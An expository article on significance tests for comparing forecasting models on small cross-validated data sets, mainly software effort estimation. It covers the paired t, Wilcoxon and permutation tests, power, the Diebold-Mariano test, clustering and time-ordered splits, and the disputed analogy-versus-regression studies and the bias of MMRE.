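# Statistical tests for comparing forecasting models on small, cross-validated data sets

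## Comparing two models on a few dozen projects

A statistical test for comparing forecasting models helps a researcher judge whether one model's smaller error on a set of past cases reflects a real advantage or just the luck of which cases were in the set. This is particularly hard to judge in software effort prediction, which forecasts how many person-hours or person-months a software project will take, because data sets of completed projects with known effort are often small. Azzeh and Elsheikh (2017), in *Learning Best K analogies from Data Distribution for Case-Based Software Effort Estimation*, used nine data sets. The smallest has 15 projects, and six have fewer than 70.

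Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, examined whether a combination of several models predicts effort better than the best single model. On three data sets of 63, 77 and 499 projects, every combination rule they tried lowered the average error, by 1.3 to 8.6%, but they could not distinguish any of these gains from zero.

### Held-out predictions

Suppose a researcher has n completed projects and two learning procedures, A and B. A learning procedure is the full method for turning training data into a predictor, including any tuning of its settings. A fitted model is the predictor that the procedure produces from one training set. For example, A might be a regression of effort on system size, and B might be estimation by analogy, which predicts a project's effort from the known effort of the most similar past projects.

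A model's error on the projects used to train it usually understates its error on new ones, so cross-validation tests the model on projects kept out of training. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher randomly divides the data into k parts, called folds, trains on all but one, predicts the projects in the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been predicted. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, in which each fold is a single project. Repeated cross-validation runs the k-fold scheme several times with different random divisions. For each modelling procedure, k-fold requires fitting k models, leave-one-out requires n, where n is the number of projects, and R repetitions of k-fold require R times k. The repetitions show how much the result depends on one arbitrary division of the data, but they don't add new projects, just as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026)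 point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that they don't add new patients to medical data.

Researchers who study software effort estimation have not agreed on how to split projects into training and test sets. *A Baseline Model for Software Effort Estimation* (2021) lists some studies with test sets of ten projects and others with test sets of one, and its software supports leave-one-out, k-fold and repeated random splits. *Do Not Take It for Granted* (2022), a comparison of open-source libraries for effort estimation, uses leave-one-out because it involves no random choice, so anyone who repeats the analysis gets the same training and test sets.

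Under any cross-validation scheme, each procedure produces a held-out prediction for each project. The absolute residual is the size of the prediction error, ignoring its sign, and the mean absolute residual (MAR) is its average over all projects. The procedure with the lower MAR looks better, but exactly what it is better at needs careful interpretation.

### Fitted models and learning procedures

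A company that wants to estimate its next project needs to know which of two fitted models will be more accurate. A researcher who proposes a new method is making a different claim, namely that the procedure will tend to produce better models on other data sets of similar size. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, write the two targets down separately. With absolute error as the measure, the risk of a fitted model f is its expected error on a new project (X, Y), with the model held fixed:

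R(f) = E[ |Y − f(X)| given f ]

The risk of procedure A at training size n is the average of that quantity over random training sets of n projects:

Rₙ(A) = E[ R(fₙ) ], where fₙ is the model that A produces from n projects

A low value of the first can be a fortunate draw of training data. Only the second supports a general statement about the method.

In the 1990s, Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* illustrated the distinction between comparing fitted models and comparing learning procedures with two products. The maker of an instrument that classifies blood cells ships one fitted model and wants the most accurate one available. The maker of an e-mail program that learns each user's junk mail ships a learning procedure, and must choose the procedure that does well on training data nobody has seen yet. A separate test set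 settles the first case if there is plenty of data. Dietterich observed that when there is too little data to set some aside, researchers tend to find out which procedure usually does better at that sample size and use the model it produces.

Cross-validation is better suited to the question about procedures. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that, for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validated error estimates the average error over many training sets better than it estimates the error of the particular model fitted to the data. Ten-fold cross-validation on 77 projects still trains each model on only about 69, so the researcher must assume that the difference in error between A and B would be much the same with all 77.

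A test that compares procedures must also account for more sources of random variation. Dietterich listed four: the choice of test cases, the choice of training cases, randomness within the procedure (such as a neural network's random starting weights) and errors in the recorded outcomes. A test that accounts only for the first will understate the uncertainty in a comparison of procedures.

### What a significance test reports

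The null hypothesis is the assumption of no difference, here that A and B have the same expected error. A test reduces the data to one number, the test statistic. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress the role of those other assumptions. A small p-value indicates that the data fit badly with the whole set of assumptions, but not which one is wrong. The null hypothesis may be false, or the errors may not be independent.

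By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is at or below 0.05. The Type I error rate is how often a test gives a significant result when no difference exists, and under this convention it equals 5% if the test's assumptions hold. Power is how often the test gives a significant result when a difference of a given size does exist. Both are frequencies over many hypothetical repetitions of a study. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the two procedures have a 3% chance of being equal, and a p-value of 0.40 is not evidence that they are equal, because the same data are also compatible with many nonzero differences. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found these misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training.

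### Ten projects, three tests

The following invented example has ten projects, with all figures in person-hours. The paired difference is A's absolute residual minus B's, so a positive value means B's forecast was closer.

| Project | Actual effort | Residual of A | Residual of B | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 310 | 190 | +120 |
| 2 | 800 | 140 | 160 | −20 |
| 3 | 2,600 | 620 | 470 | +150 |
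| 4 | 950 | 230 | 190 | +40 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 280 | 330 | −50 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 450 | 370 | +80 |
| 7 | 600 | 110 | 100 | +10 |
| 8 | 2,200 | 540 | 440 | +100 |
| 9 | 1,400 | 360 | 290 | +70 |
| 10 | 3,100 | 790 | 630 | +160 |
| Mean | | 383 | 317 | +66 |

**The paired t test** divides the mean difference by its standard error. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 70.6 hours, so the standard error is 70.6 / √10 = 22.3 hours and t = 66 / 22.3 = 2.96. If the differences are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, this ratio follows a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, and a value at least this far from zero in either direction occurs 1.6% of the time (p = 0.016).

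**The Wilcoxon signed-rank test** replaces the exact sizes of the differences with their ranks. The analyst ranks the differences by absolute value, from project 7 (10 hours, rank 1) to project 10 (160 hours, rank 10), and adds up the ranks favouring each model. The two differences in favour of A have ranks 2 and 4, which sum to 6; the eight in favour of B sum to 49. Under the null hypothesis, each difference was equally likely to favour either model, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs are equally likely. In 14 of them, the ranks favouring A sum to 6 or less, and in another 14, the ranks favouring B do. The p-value is therefore 28/1,024, or 0.027.

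**The sign-flip permutation test** uses the same 1,024 patterns but also takes into account the size of each difference in hours. If the two procedures are interchangeable, swapping the labels A and B on any one project only reverses the sign of its difference. The analyst reverses signs in every possible combination and counts how often the mean difference is at least 66 hours from zero. This happens in 24 patterns, so the p-value is 0.023. Forty projects would have about a trillion patterns, so in practice researchers draw a random sample of them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a study of how far automatic scores can stand in for human ratings, used 1,000.

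The two tests that count sign patterns cannot give p-values below a certain minimum. With ten pairs, the minimum for the Wilcoxon test is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. *GraphNetz* (2026), a benchmarking framework for neural networks on graph data, contrasts this limit with the t test, which has none. With five projects, the minimum is 2/32, or 0.0625, so neither test could reach the 5% level whatever the data.

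All three tests use the differences within projects. The Mann-Whitney test, confusingly also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, ignores the pairing and treats the residuals of A and B as if they came from unrelated projects. In the example, it compares every residual of A with every residual of B. A's residual is larger in 57 of the 100 comparisons, against 50 expected by chance, and the p-value is about 0.6, so the test gives little evidence that B is better. The residuals run from 100 to 790 hours, mostly because large projects produce large errors under either procedure. This spread, which pairing removes, hides the average gap of 66 hours.

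Azzeh and Elsheikh made this mistake when evaluating a new way of choosing the number of similar projects for estimation by analogy. They applied the rank-sum test, which is unpaired, to absolute residuals from the same projects. On the 18 projects of the Telecom data set, their method had a mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE, the average of each absolute residual divided by the actual effort) of 36%, against 115% for analogy with eight neighbours, yet the p-value was 0.91. They attributed the weak results on small data sets to the projects being few and very different. Part of the discrepancy may also come from the measure, since the test used absolute rather than relative errors. But an unpaired test on 18 projects that varied so much had little chance of detecting a difference between the methods.

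### One very large project

Effort data usually contain a few projects far larger than the rest. Suppose project 10 had been ten times as big and both residuals had grown with it, to 7,900 hours for A and 6,300 for B. Its difference would then be +1,600 hours, or −1,600 if B had made the larger of the two errors.

| Difference on project 10 | Mean difference | Paired t | Signed-rank | Sign-flip |
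|---|---|---|---|---|
| +160 | +66 | p = 0.016 | p = 0.027 | p = 0.023 |
| +1,600 | +210 | p = 0.21 | p = 0.027 | p = 0.023 |
| −1,600 | −110 | p = 0.53 | p = 0.28 | p = 0.98 |

In the second row, B's average advantage has more than tripled, but the t test is no longer significant because the large value raises the standard deviation even more than the mean. The signed-rank p-value is unchanged because project 10 already had the highest rank.

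In the third row, the mean now favours A by 110 hours, while B is still closer on seven of the ten projects and the ranks still favour B (39 against 16). Neither result is significant, but they point in opposite directions because they concern different quantities, which is a more fundamental difference than sensitivity to outliers. A company that pays for every hour of error would care about the mean, while one that wants the closer estimate on an ordinary project might prefer the ranks.

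A significant signed-rank result is also harder to interpret than textbooks suggest, because the test assumes that the differences are symmetric around their centre. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026), written for researchers in information retrieval, argues that the null hypothesis therefore combines a zero mean with symmetry, so a significant result may reflect only asymmetry in the differences. According to *The robusTest package* (2022), the test also does not in general have the correct error rate when used to test the median. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, acknowledges that a strict user would check for symmetry first, but that this check is commonly skipped. Symmetry is a substantial assumption for effort data because project sizes are so uneven.

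Where the assumptions hold, the choice among the three paired tests matters little. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons of two AI systems on 20 to 100 shared test items. On continuous scores, the paired t, signed-rank and permutation tests all had Type I error rates between 4.8 and 4.9% and detected true differences about 54% of the time. The sign test, which uses only the direction of each difference, detected them 44% of the time. Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test for such data, partly because it is slightly more conservative in small samples. These simulations are less informative about skewed differences because, for the real benchmark data, Arawjo created the "no difference" condition by randomly swapping the two systems' scores on each item, which makes the differences symmetric.

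### What a small data set can detect

A rough calculation shows how large the true difference must be for a test to be likely to detect it. The observed mean difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to reach that threshold, the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. The standard error is the standard deviation of the n paired differences divided by √n, so the detectable difference is about 2.8/√n standard deviations.

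The second column of the table below gives this figure for four sample sizes. The other two columns assume a modest true difference of 0.2 standard deviations and use the same normal approximation, along with a formula discussed below.

| Projects | Difference detectable with 80% power | Power if the true difference is 0.2 | Average exaggeration when significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.66 | 14% | 2.9 times |
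| 40 | 0.44 | 24% | 2.0 times |
| 77 | 0.32 | 42% | 1.5 times |
| 200 | 0.20 | 81% | 1.1 times |

The normal approximation somewhat understates the detectable difference for the smallest samples, because the t distribution has heavier tails. With 18 projects, the detectable difference is closer to 0.70. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many projects, and few effort data sets can grow fourfold. A non-significant result on 18 or 40 projects is therefore likely even if the new procedure is modestly better.

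Significant results from such studies tend to exaggerate the difference between the models. With 18 projects, an observed difference must reach about 0.46 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true difference is 0.2, every study that passes this threshold overstates it at least twofold. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that when an estimate is normally distributed and unbiased, significant results overstate the true effect on average, and do so more as power falls. The last column of the table comes from their formula. They also proved that when power is below about 50%, the usual 95% confidence interval around a significant result contains the true value less than 95% of the time.

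At very low power, even the direction of a significant effect becomes unreliable. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites an example by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, in which a study with 6% power exaggerates the effect 9.7 times on average and 24% of the significant results have the wrong sign. So in effort prediction, a large, significant improvement on 18 projects is a poor guide to the improvement on the next 18.

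### Three assumptions

All of these figures depend on conditions that cross-validated comparisons often fail to meet. One is that the projects are independent draws from a single population. Projects from one company may share staff and clients, and they follow one another in time. The Desharnais data set covers projects completed between 1983 and 1988, and a random split lets a model learn from later projects to predict earlier ones. Under random splits, a simple average of the models looked 5.8% better than the best single model. It was slightly worse than that model when Ihsine and Ihsine trained on projects completed up to 1986 and tested on later ones.

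The tests also assume that the results from different folds are independent. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their projects, so ten folds provide less information than ten separate experiments would.

The last assumption is that both models are equally well tuned. A researcher may spend weeks adjusting the settings of a new procedure and run the other with the defaults. A small p-value may then be good evidence that the two sets of predictions differ in accuracy and still be little help in deciding which procedure is better.

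## Tests for forecast errors that depend on each other (from 1995)

The paired t test assumes that each difference between two models' errors is independent of the others. Economic forecasters can rarely assume this. Suppose a forecaster predicts inflation four quarters ahead, every quarter. An oil shock then makes all four forecasts from the year before it less accurate, and one model may have smaller errors several times in a row because of that single event. In 1995, the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test that allows for dependence between errors.

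### The Diebold-Mariano test

The analyst chooses a loss function L, such as the squared or absolute error, and computes the loss difference at each of T dates:

dₜ = L(e₁ₜ) − L(e₂ₜ)

Here e₁ₜ and e₂ₜ are the errors of the two forecasts. With absolute error, dₜ is the familiar paired difference, with dates in place of projects. The null hypothesis is that its expected value is zero. The test statistic divides the mean difference d̄ by its standard error:

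DM = d̄ / √(ω̂² / T), where ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + γ̂₂ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁)

In this formula, h is the forecast horizon and γ̂₀ is the ordinary variance of the differences. The other terms are autocovariances, which measure how differences j dates apart vary together:

γ̂ⱼ = (1/T) Σ (dₜ − d̄)(dₜ₋ⱼ − d̄)

If neighbouring differences tend to lie on the same side of the mean, these terms are positive and the standard error grows. The sum stops at h − 1 because errors of optimal h-step-ahead forecasts are uncorrelated when they are h or more dates apart. In a large sample, a statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

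In small samples, the test gives too many significant results. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, therefore multiplied the statistic by

√((T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T)

and took the critical value from a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. With 20 forecasts and a horizon of four, the factor is √(13.6/20), or about 0.82, and the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.09. The original statistic must then reach about 2.54 to be significant. The correction matters less in longer series. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine learning with the Phillips curve, applies it to just over 200 observations, where even a horizon of 12 would give a factor of 0.94.

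For forecasts one step ahead (h = 1), the formula includes no autocovariances, and the corrected test is exactly the paired t test. Using it with h = 1 on cross-validated projects therefore does not account for dependence between the projects.

### When the variance estimate is unreliable

The estimate ω̂² can be negative, in which case the statistic cannot be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six steps ahead and found that this happened about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes the result automatically significant. In the worst simulated cases, this rule raised the Type I error rate of a 10% test to almost 50%.

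A positive variance estimate from a short series is still imprecise, which the normal distribution does not take into account. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, used two variance estimates that cannot be negative and paired them with larger critical values. The fixed-b version gives declining weights to the autocovariances up to a lag of about √T. For 40 forecasts, its 5% critical value is about 2.41. The fixed-m version estimates the variance from the slowest cycles in the series and uses a t distribution. For 40 forecasts, this distribution has only six degrees of freedom, and the critical value is 2.45.

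Their comparison of professional forecasters with a no-change forecast illustrates the effect. For current-quarter US unemployment over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016, the original statistic was 2.83, which is clearly significant. But successive loss differences had a correlation of 0.67, and the original formula ignores this correlation at this horizon. The fixed-b and fixed-m statistics were 1.81 and 1.57, and neither was significant even at the 10% level.

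In *ForeComp*, a software package that implements these tests, Shin and Schor (2026) measured the tests' Type I error rates on simulated series of 75 forecasts. The nominal rate was 5%, and the loss differences could stay correlated for longer than the forecast horizon implies.

| Test | 1 step ahead | 3 steps ahead | 12 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold-Mariano | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
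| With the 1997 correction | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Fixed-b | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

The 1997 correction removes only part of the problem at long horizons. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse still recommend it for one-step forecasts without serial correlation, because in that case the fixed-m test has noticeably less power in very small samples.

A long series can also contain little information. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared neural networks with a no-change forecast of the S&P 500 index, and 966 trading days were too few to distinguish their accuracy. The paper attributes this to low power and does not conclude that the forecasts are equally accurate. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) shows that, for forecasts of extreme events, the real sample size is the number of outcomes outside the predicted range. When few such outcomes are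 likely, any valid test has almost no power, and the Diebold-Mariano test can give a significant result whichever forecast is better.

### Forecasts, models and methods

The Diebold-Mariano test needs only the outcomes and two sets of forecasts, which may come from equations, surveys or guesswork. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, complained that much of the later literature used the test to compare models, which he had not intended. He argued that researchers who want to know which model describes the data better have simpler and more convincing methods that use the full sample. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) replied that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts such as surveys, because such data are scarce.

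Giacomini and White, in the working paper *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2003, published as an article in 2006), proposed testing the whole forecasting method rather than the model alone. The method includes the model, the way of estimating its parameters and the choice of past data. Suppose that effort depends only on system size. A regression on size alone and a regression on size plus eight irrelevant features would give identical forecasts if the analyst knew the true coefficients, so a test of the models at those values would find no difference. With 77 projects, however, the larger regression must estimate eight useless coefficients and will usually forecast worse, and Giacomini and White count this as a real difference between the methods.

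By "forecasting method" they mean something close to a learning procedure. They also ask whether information available today predicts which method will do better next time. A company might find that analogy is more accurate for small projects and regression for large ones, even if the two methods' average errors are equal.

### How clusters shrink the sample

Software projects have no single time order because several may run at once in different companies, so an analyst cannot simply add autocovariances at lags one, two and three. But projects cluster by company, team and period, and a model that suits one project in a cluster may suit the others.

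Suppose that n projects fall into clusters of m projects each, and that the paired differences of any two projects in the same cluster have correlation ρ. If each difference has variance σ², the variance of their mean is

(σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets has the same role as the autocovariances in the Diebold-Mariano test, but it accounts for correlation between projects in the same company rather than between nearby dates. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent projects that would be equally informative.

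Turhan and Mendes, in *A Comparison of Cross- versus Single-company Effort Prediction Models for Web Projects*, used 125 projects from eight companies, an average of 15.6 each. If ρ were 0.2, a value chosen here for illustration, the factor would be 1 + 14.6 × 0.2, or about 3.9, and the 125 projects would provide as much information as about 32 independent ones. A test that treated all 125 as independent would understate the standard error by half and, when no difference existed, would report a significant one about 32% of the time. The companies contributed between six and 31 projects each, and this imbalance would reduce the effective number to about 27.

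The correlation that matters is between the paired differences, and it may be much lower than the correlation in effort. If a company's projects all overrun, both models underestimate them, and pairing removes much of the shared error. Researchers can estimate ρ from the differences, but only roughly with eight companies.

Near-duplicates are an extreme case. If a public data set contains two almost identical records of one project, they form a cluster of two with ρ near 1 and count as about one project. They also distort the comparison, because leave-one-out cross-validation holds out one record and leaves the other in the training data, where estimation by analogy can copy its effort. A regression fitted to all the projects benefits much less. A larger standard error does not remove the advantage this gives analogy, so the analyst has to find the duplicates and keep them on the same side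 of every split.

Different studies can share projects too. Turhan and Mendes describe five earlier comparisons that drew on the same growing database of web projects. The fourth reused the 83 projects of the third, and the fifth used all 195 then available. Turhan and Mendes took their own 125 projects from those 195. Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than agreement among studies that use separate samples.

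### Allowing for companies

An analyst can keep the original predictions and calculate a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each company before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ over companies of [ Σ over its projects of (dᵢ − d̄) ]² )

This uses every project, but with eight companies it depends on only eight sums, and the company with 31 projects may dominate them. The estimate is imprecise and tends to be too small, like a variance estimate from a short time series.

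A simpler option is to average the paired differences within each company and run a t test on the eight averages. The critical value is then 2.36. A company with six projects counts as much as one with 31. Shin and Schor include a time-series version of this test, which averages over blocks of consecutive dates. In their simulations with 1,000 one-step forecasts and the Type I error rate held at 5%, the test detected a true difference 19% of the time with two blocks, 57% with five and 71% with ten. The fixed-b test detected it 81% of the time.

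Both approaches change the estimate of uncertainty but not the predictions. If other projects from the same company remain in the training set, the errors show how well a procedure forecasts for a company already in the data. Holding out whole companies measures how well it forecasts for a new company, which is usually harder. When Turhan and Mendes trained regressions on seven companies and predicted effort at the eighth, the forecasts were significantly worse than those of regressions trained on that company's own projects. The two were comparable when the outside data was limited to the most similar projects, but predicting the median past effort was consistently better than either.

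Holding out whole companies also reduces the training data. Removing the largest company leaves 94 of the 125 projects, compared with 124 under leave-one-out. The analyst still needs to calculate the standard error by company, because errors within a held-out company can remain correlated. Overlapping training sets also make the folds depend on each other, which requires a separate correction.

### Splitting by date

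Time-ordered validation trains each model only on earlier projects. In *Investigating the use of chronological split for software effort estimation*, Lokan and Mendes (2009) compared making a separate split for each project with dividing the data at a chosen date.

The evidence on whether time order matters is mixed. In *Realistic Assessment of Software Effort Estimation Models*, Sigweni, Shepperd and Turchi (2016) compared leave-one-out with a scheme that predicts projects in time order, starting with the three oldest as the training set and adding each project after predicting it. They tested three versions of estimation by analogy that weight project features differently. On the 77 Desharnais projects, the mean absolute residual (MAR) was 2,160 person-hours under leave-one-out and 2,456 in time order, which is 14% higher. On 406 Finnish projects, it was 48% higher in time order.

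These figures combine the effect of time with that of training-set size. The growing training sets were on average only about half as large as those in leave-one-out, which alone would raise the error. Adding projects in random order would have shown by how much. For choosing between procedures, a change in the gap between their errors also matters more than a rise in all errors. Sigweni and colleagues found no sign of such a change on the Desharnais data (p = 0.67) and weak evidence of one on the Finnish data (p = 0.046).

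They also cite an earlier study of only 16 projects, by MacDonell and Shepperd, which found significant differences between leave-one-out and time-ordered validation. By contrast, Lokan and Mendes (2009), in *Using Chronological Splitting to Compare Cross- and Single-company Effort Models*, found that splitting by date did not affect accuracy. They had 450 projects from a single company and 741 from others, and trained only on projects completed before the project being predicted started. Their larger samples, or their use of stepwise regression instead of analogy, may explain the different result. Sigweni and colleagues conclude that researchers should always respect time order, since they cannot tell in advance when it will matter.

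Following that advice on a small data set makes differences harder to detect. If a researcher trains on the first 50 of 77 projects and tests on the last 27, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power rises from 0.32 to 0.54 standard deviations. Growing the training set one project at a time keeps nearly all the projects for testing, but the early models are trained on only a few. The gap between two procedures may then change as the data accumulate, for example if one needs more projects to work well. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu showed that when the average loss difference varies over time in this way, the standard Diebold-Mariano test overestimates the variance and can lose power. Giacomini and White instead train on a window of limited length that drops the oldest data, but a researcher with 77 projects has little data to spare.

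## Effort prediction studies disagree about the best model (1997 to 2005)

According to Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd in *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, studies of software effort prediction before 1999 tended to draw conclusions without testing for significance. Economists were refining tests for dependent forecast errors during the same period. Different effort prediction studies reached opposite conclusions about the same methods, partly because their data sets were small and partly because of how researchers measured error. Significance tests would not have changed the part of the disagreement that came from measuring error.

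### Nine data sets and no test

Shepperd and Schofield (1997), in *Estimating software project effort using analogies*, proposed estimation by analogy as an alternative to formulas. Their software, ANGEL, describes each project by features such as the number of interfaces, and rescales the features so that all have equal weight. The distance between two projects a and b with p features is

d(a, b) = √( (a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₚ − bₚ)² )

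The software finds the k completed projects closest to the new one and predicts its effort from theirs, for instance by taking the average. The competing method was stepwise regression, which builds a linear formula by adding or dropping features according to how much they improve the fit.

Shepperd and Schofield compared analogy with regression by leave-one-out cross-validation on nine industrial data sets with 275 projects in total. They excluded features such as lines of code, which nobody knows until a project is nearly finished. They reported that analogy outperformed regression on all nine data sets.

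Shepperd (2025), a retrospective also titled *Estimating software project effort using analogies*, describes the reasoning behind this conclusion as close to vote counting. Two accuracy scores and nine data sets gave 18 comparisons, and analogy did at least as well as regression in all of them. Shepperd also writes that he and Schofield had a preferred outcome, which may have influenced their choices without their noticing, and that they reported the best results without showing how much the results varied.

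A count of wins is still some evidence. If the two methods were equally accurate and the data sets independent, the same method would win on all nine only 2 times in 512, or 0.4% of the time. But the count doesn't show how large each win was. It can also mislead if the accuracy score is biased towards one method, because that method can then win on every data set, and adding more data sets does not average the bias out.

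### Contradictory results

Erik Stensrud and Ingunn Myrtveit were among the first to use significance tests in these comparisons. In 1998 they suggested a paired t test on the two models' relative errors, according to *What accuracy statistics really measure* (Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues, 2001). *A controlled experiment to assess the benefits of estimating with analogy* (Myrtveit and Stensrud, 1999) tried to replicate the earlier success of analogy under more realistic conditions. In the experiment, 68 experienced practitioners each estimated a project from a data set of 48 with the help of an analogy tool or a regression model. Their estimates from the historical data alone served as the control.

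The results disagreed with those of the earlier studies, and Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd later cited the experiment as evidence that regression is better than analogy. But Myrtveit and Stensrud had originally concluded that neither their own results nor the earlier ones were robust enough to support a general claim, because the outcome depended on the data set, the rules for removing outliers, the accuracy score, the significance level and the people using the tools.

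Results for other methods were equally mixed. Myrtveit and colleagues list one study in which regression trees did better than regression and another in which they did worse, and a similar pair of studies for neural networks.

Carolyn Mair and Martin Shepperd reviewed 20 papers comparing analogy with regression. Nine favoured analogy, seven favoured regression and four found no strong evidence either way. If a coin toss had decided the winner in each of the 16 papers that had one, a split at least as uneven as nine to seven would occur 80% of the time. That does not show that the methods are equally good, since each may be better on certain kinds of data. Mair and Shepperd looked for the reasons behind the conflict in a follow-up paper, *Looking at Comparisons of Regression and Analogy-based Software Project Cost Prediction* (2006). They found little consistency in how the 20 studies had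 been carried out and recommended stricter and more uniform protocols.

A later review of studies published up to 2012 differs sharply, with 36 results for analogy and four for regression. Shepperd points out that his review with Mair counted papers, while the later one counted every combination of a study and a data set, so a paper with nine data sets could contribute nine results. Results from one paper share the same software, analysts and accuracy scores, so they are not independent.

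Menzies and Shepperd (2012), in *Special issue on repeatable results in software engineering prediction*, called this problem "conclusion instability", meaning that what holds for one project does not hold for the next.

### The luck of the split

Some of these studies used a random hold-out design, in which researchers train the models on a random part of the data and test them on the rest. The results vary somewhat with the split, and researchers often tried only a few splits.

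In *Making inferences with small numbers of training sets*, Kirsopp and Shepperd (2002) compared configurations of estimation by analogy on two data sets. They repeated the comparison with 100 random training sets so that they could put confidence limits on the results. On both data sets, conclusions from fewer than five training sets were untrustworthy. Kirsopp and Shepperd recommended using more than 20. When the real difference between the configurations was small, the outcome of a study with few training sets could be almost random.

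A short calculation shows why. Suppose that one configuration is better by δ on average over all possible splits, and that the difference varies from split to split with standard deviation s. If the researcher averages the difference over m random splits, the probability of choosing the worse configuration is roughly

Φ( −(δ/s) √m )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Training sets | Wrong choice if δ is half of s | Wrong choice if δ is a fifth of s |
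|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 42% |
| 5 | 13% | 33% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 2.3% |

Twenty training sets are therefore enough to detect a moderate difference but not a small one. One side experiment in the 1997 study had the same weakness. To find out how many past projects analogy needs, Shepperd and Schofield added projects to the training set in random order, but they repeated this only three times on each of two data sets. Accuracy seemed to level off at about ten projects.

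The method of splitting can matter as well as the number of splits. In *Resampling Methods in Software Quality Classification*, Afzal, Torkar and Feldt (2012) predicted which software modules contain faults. They used genetic programming, which evolves formulas by random variation and selection. On one of their eight data sets, the formulas detected 14% of the faulty modules in a single hold-out split, 40% on average over repeated random splits, and none under ten-fold or leave-one-out cross-validation. Some of this spread may arise because they kept the best of ten runs under every scheme except leave-one-out.

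Leave-one-out removes this source of luck, but the data set is still one sample of the projects it could have included.

### How MMRE rewards low estimates

Most of the studies in this dispute reported MMRE, the average over all projects of the magnitude of relative error (MRE), which is the absolute residual divided by the actual effort. The score is the same whether effort is in hours or months, and a 10-hour error on a 100-hour project counts as much as a 100-hour error on a 1,000-hour one. But it treats overestimates and underestimates very differently, as two projects show:

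| Actual effort | Predicted effort | Absolute residual | Error ÷ actual (MRE) | Error ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 900% | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 900% |

Both predictions are wrong by 90 hours and by a factor of ten, but the overestimate has ten times the relative error. Relative error cannot exceed 100% for an underestimate, because predicted effort cannot fall below zero, but it has no upper limit for an overestimate.

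This makes it worthwhile to guess low. Suppose a project is equally likely to take 10 hours or 100. A prediction of 10 has an expected MRE of 45%, the average of 0 and 90%. A prediction of 55, the mean, has an expected MRE of 248%, and a prediction of 100 has 450%. The expected absolute residual is 45 hours in all three cases. A model that always predicted the lower figure would score far better on MMRE, even though its average error in hours would be no smaller.

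Kitchenham and colleagues showed the effect on 81 projects in the Desharnais data. They fitted three regressions of effort on size and compared two popular scores, MMRE and Pred(25), which is the percentage of predictions within 25% of the actual effort. The last column gives the median ratio of estimated to actual effort, which would be 1 for a model that overestimates as often as it underestimates.

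| Model | MMRE | Pred(25) | Median estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 69.7% | 42% | 1.05 |
| Median regression | 65.2% | 42% | 1.00 |
| Regression on logarithms | 59.9% | 37% | 0.90 |

The regression on logarithms had the best MMRE of the three and the worst Pred(25), and half of its estimates were too low by about 10% or more. Kitchenham and colleagues noted that underestimates are usually the more serious mistake for a company, so favoring models that avoid overestimates may lead it to choose the wrong model.

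The regression on logarithms was significantly better than each of the other models in a paired t test and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the relative errors (p < 0.01), but a sign test showed no significant difference. All three models were tested on the projects they had been fitted to, so these results are weak evidence about how well they predict new projects. The results do show that a test on relative errors can strongly support whichever model has the lowest MMRE.

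### A simulation with a known answer

With real data, nobody knows which model is truly better. Myrtveit and colleagues therefore simulated projects from a population that they had defined themselves. They based it on 40 Finnish projects, with software size in function points, a measure of how much functionality the software provides:

ln(effort) = 1.70 + 1.05 ln(size) + u

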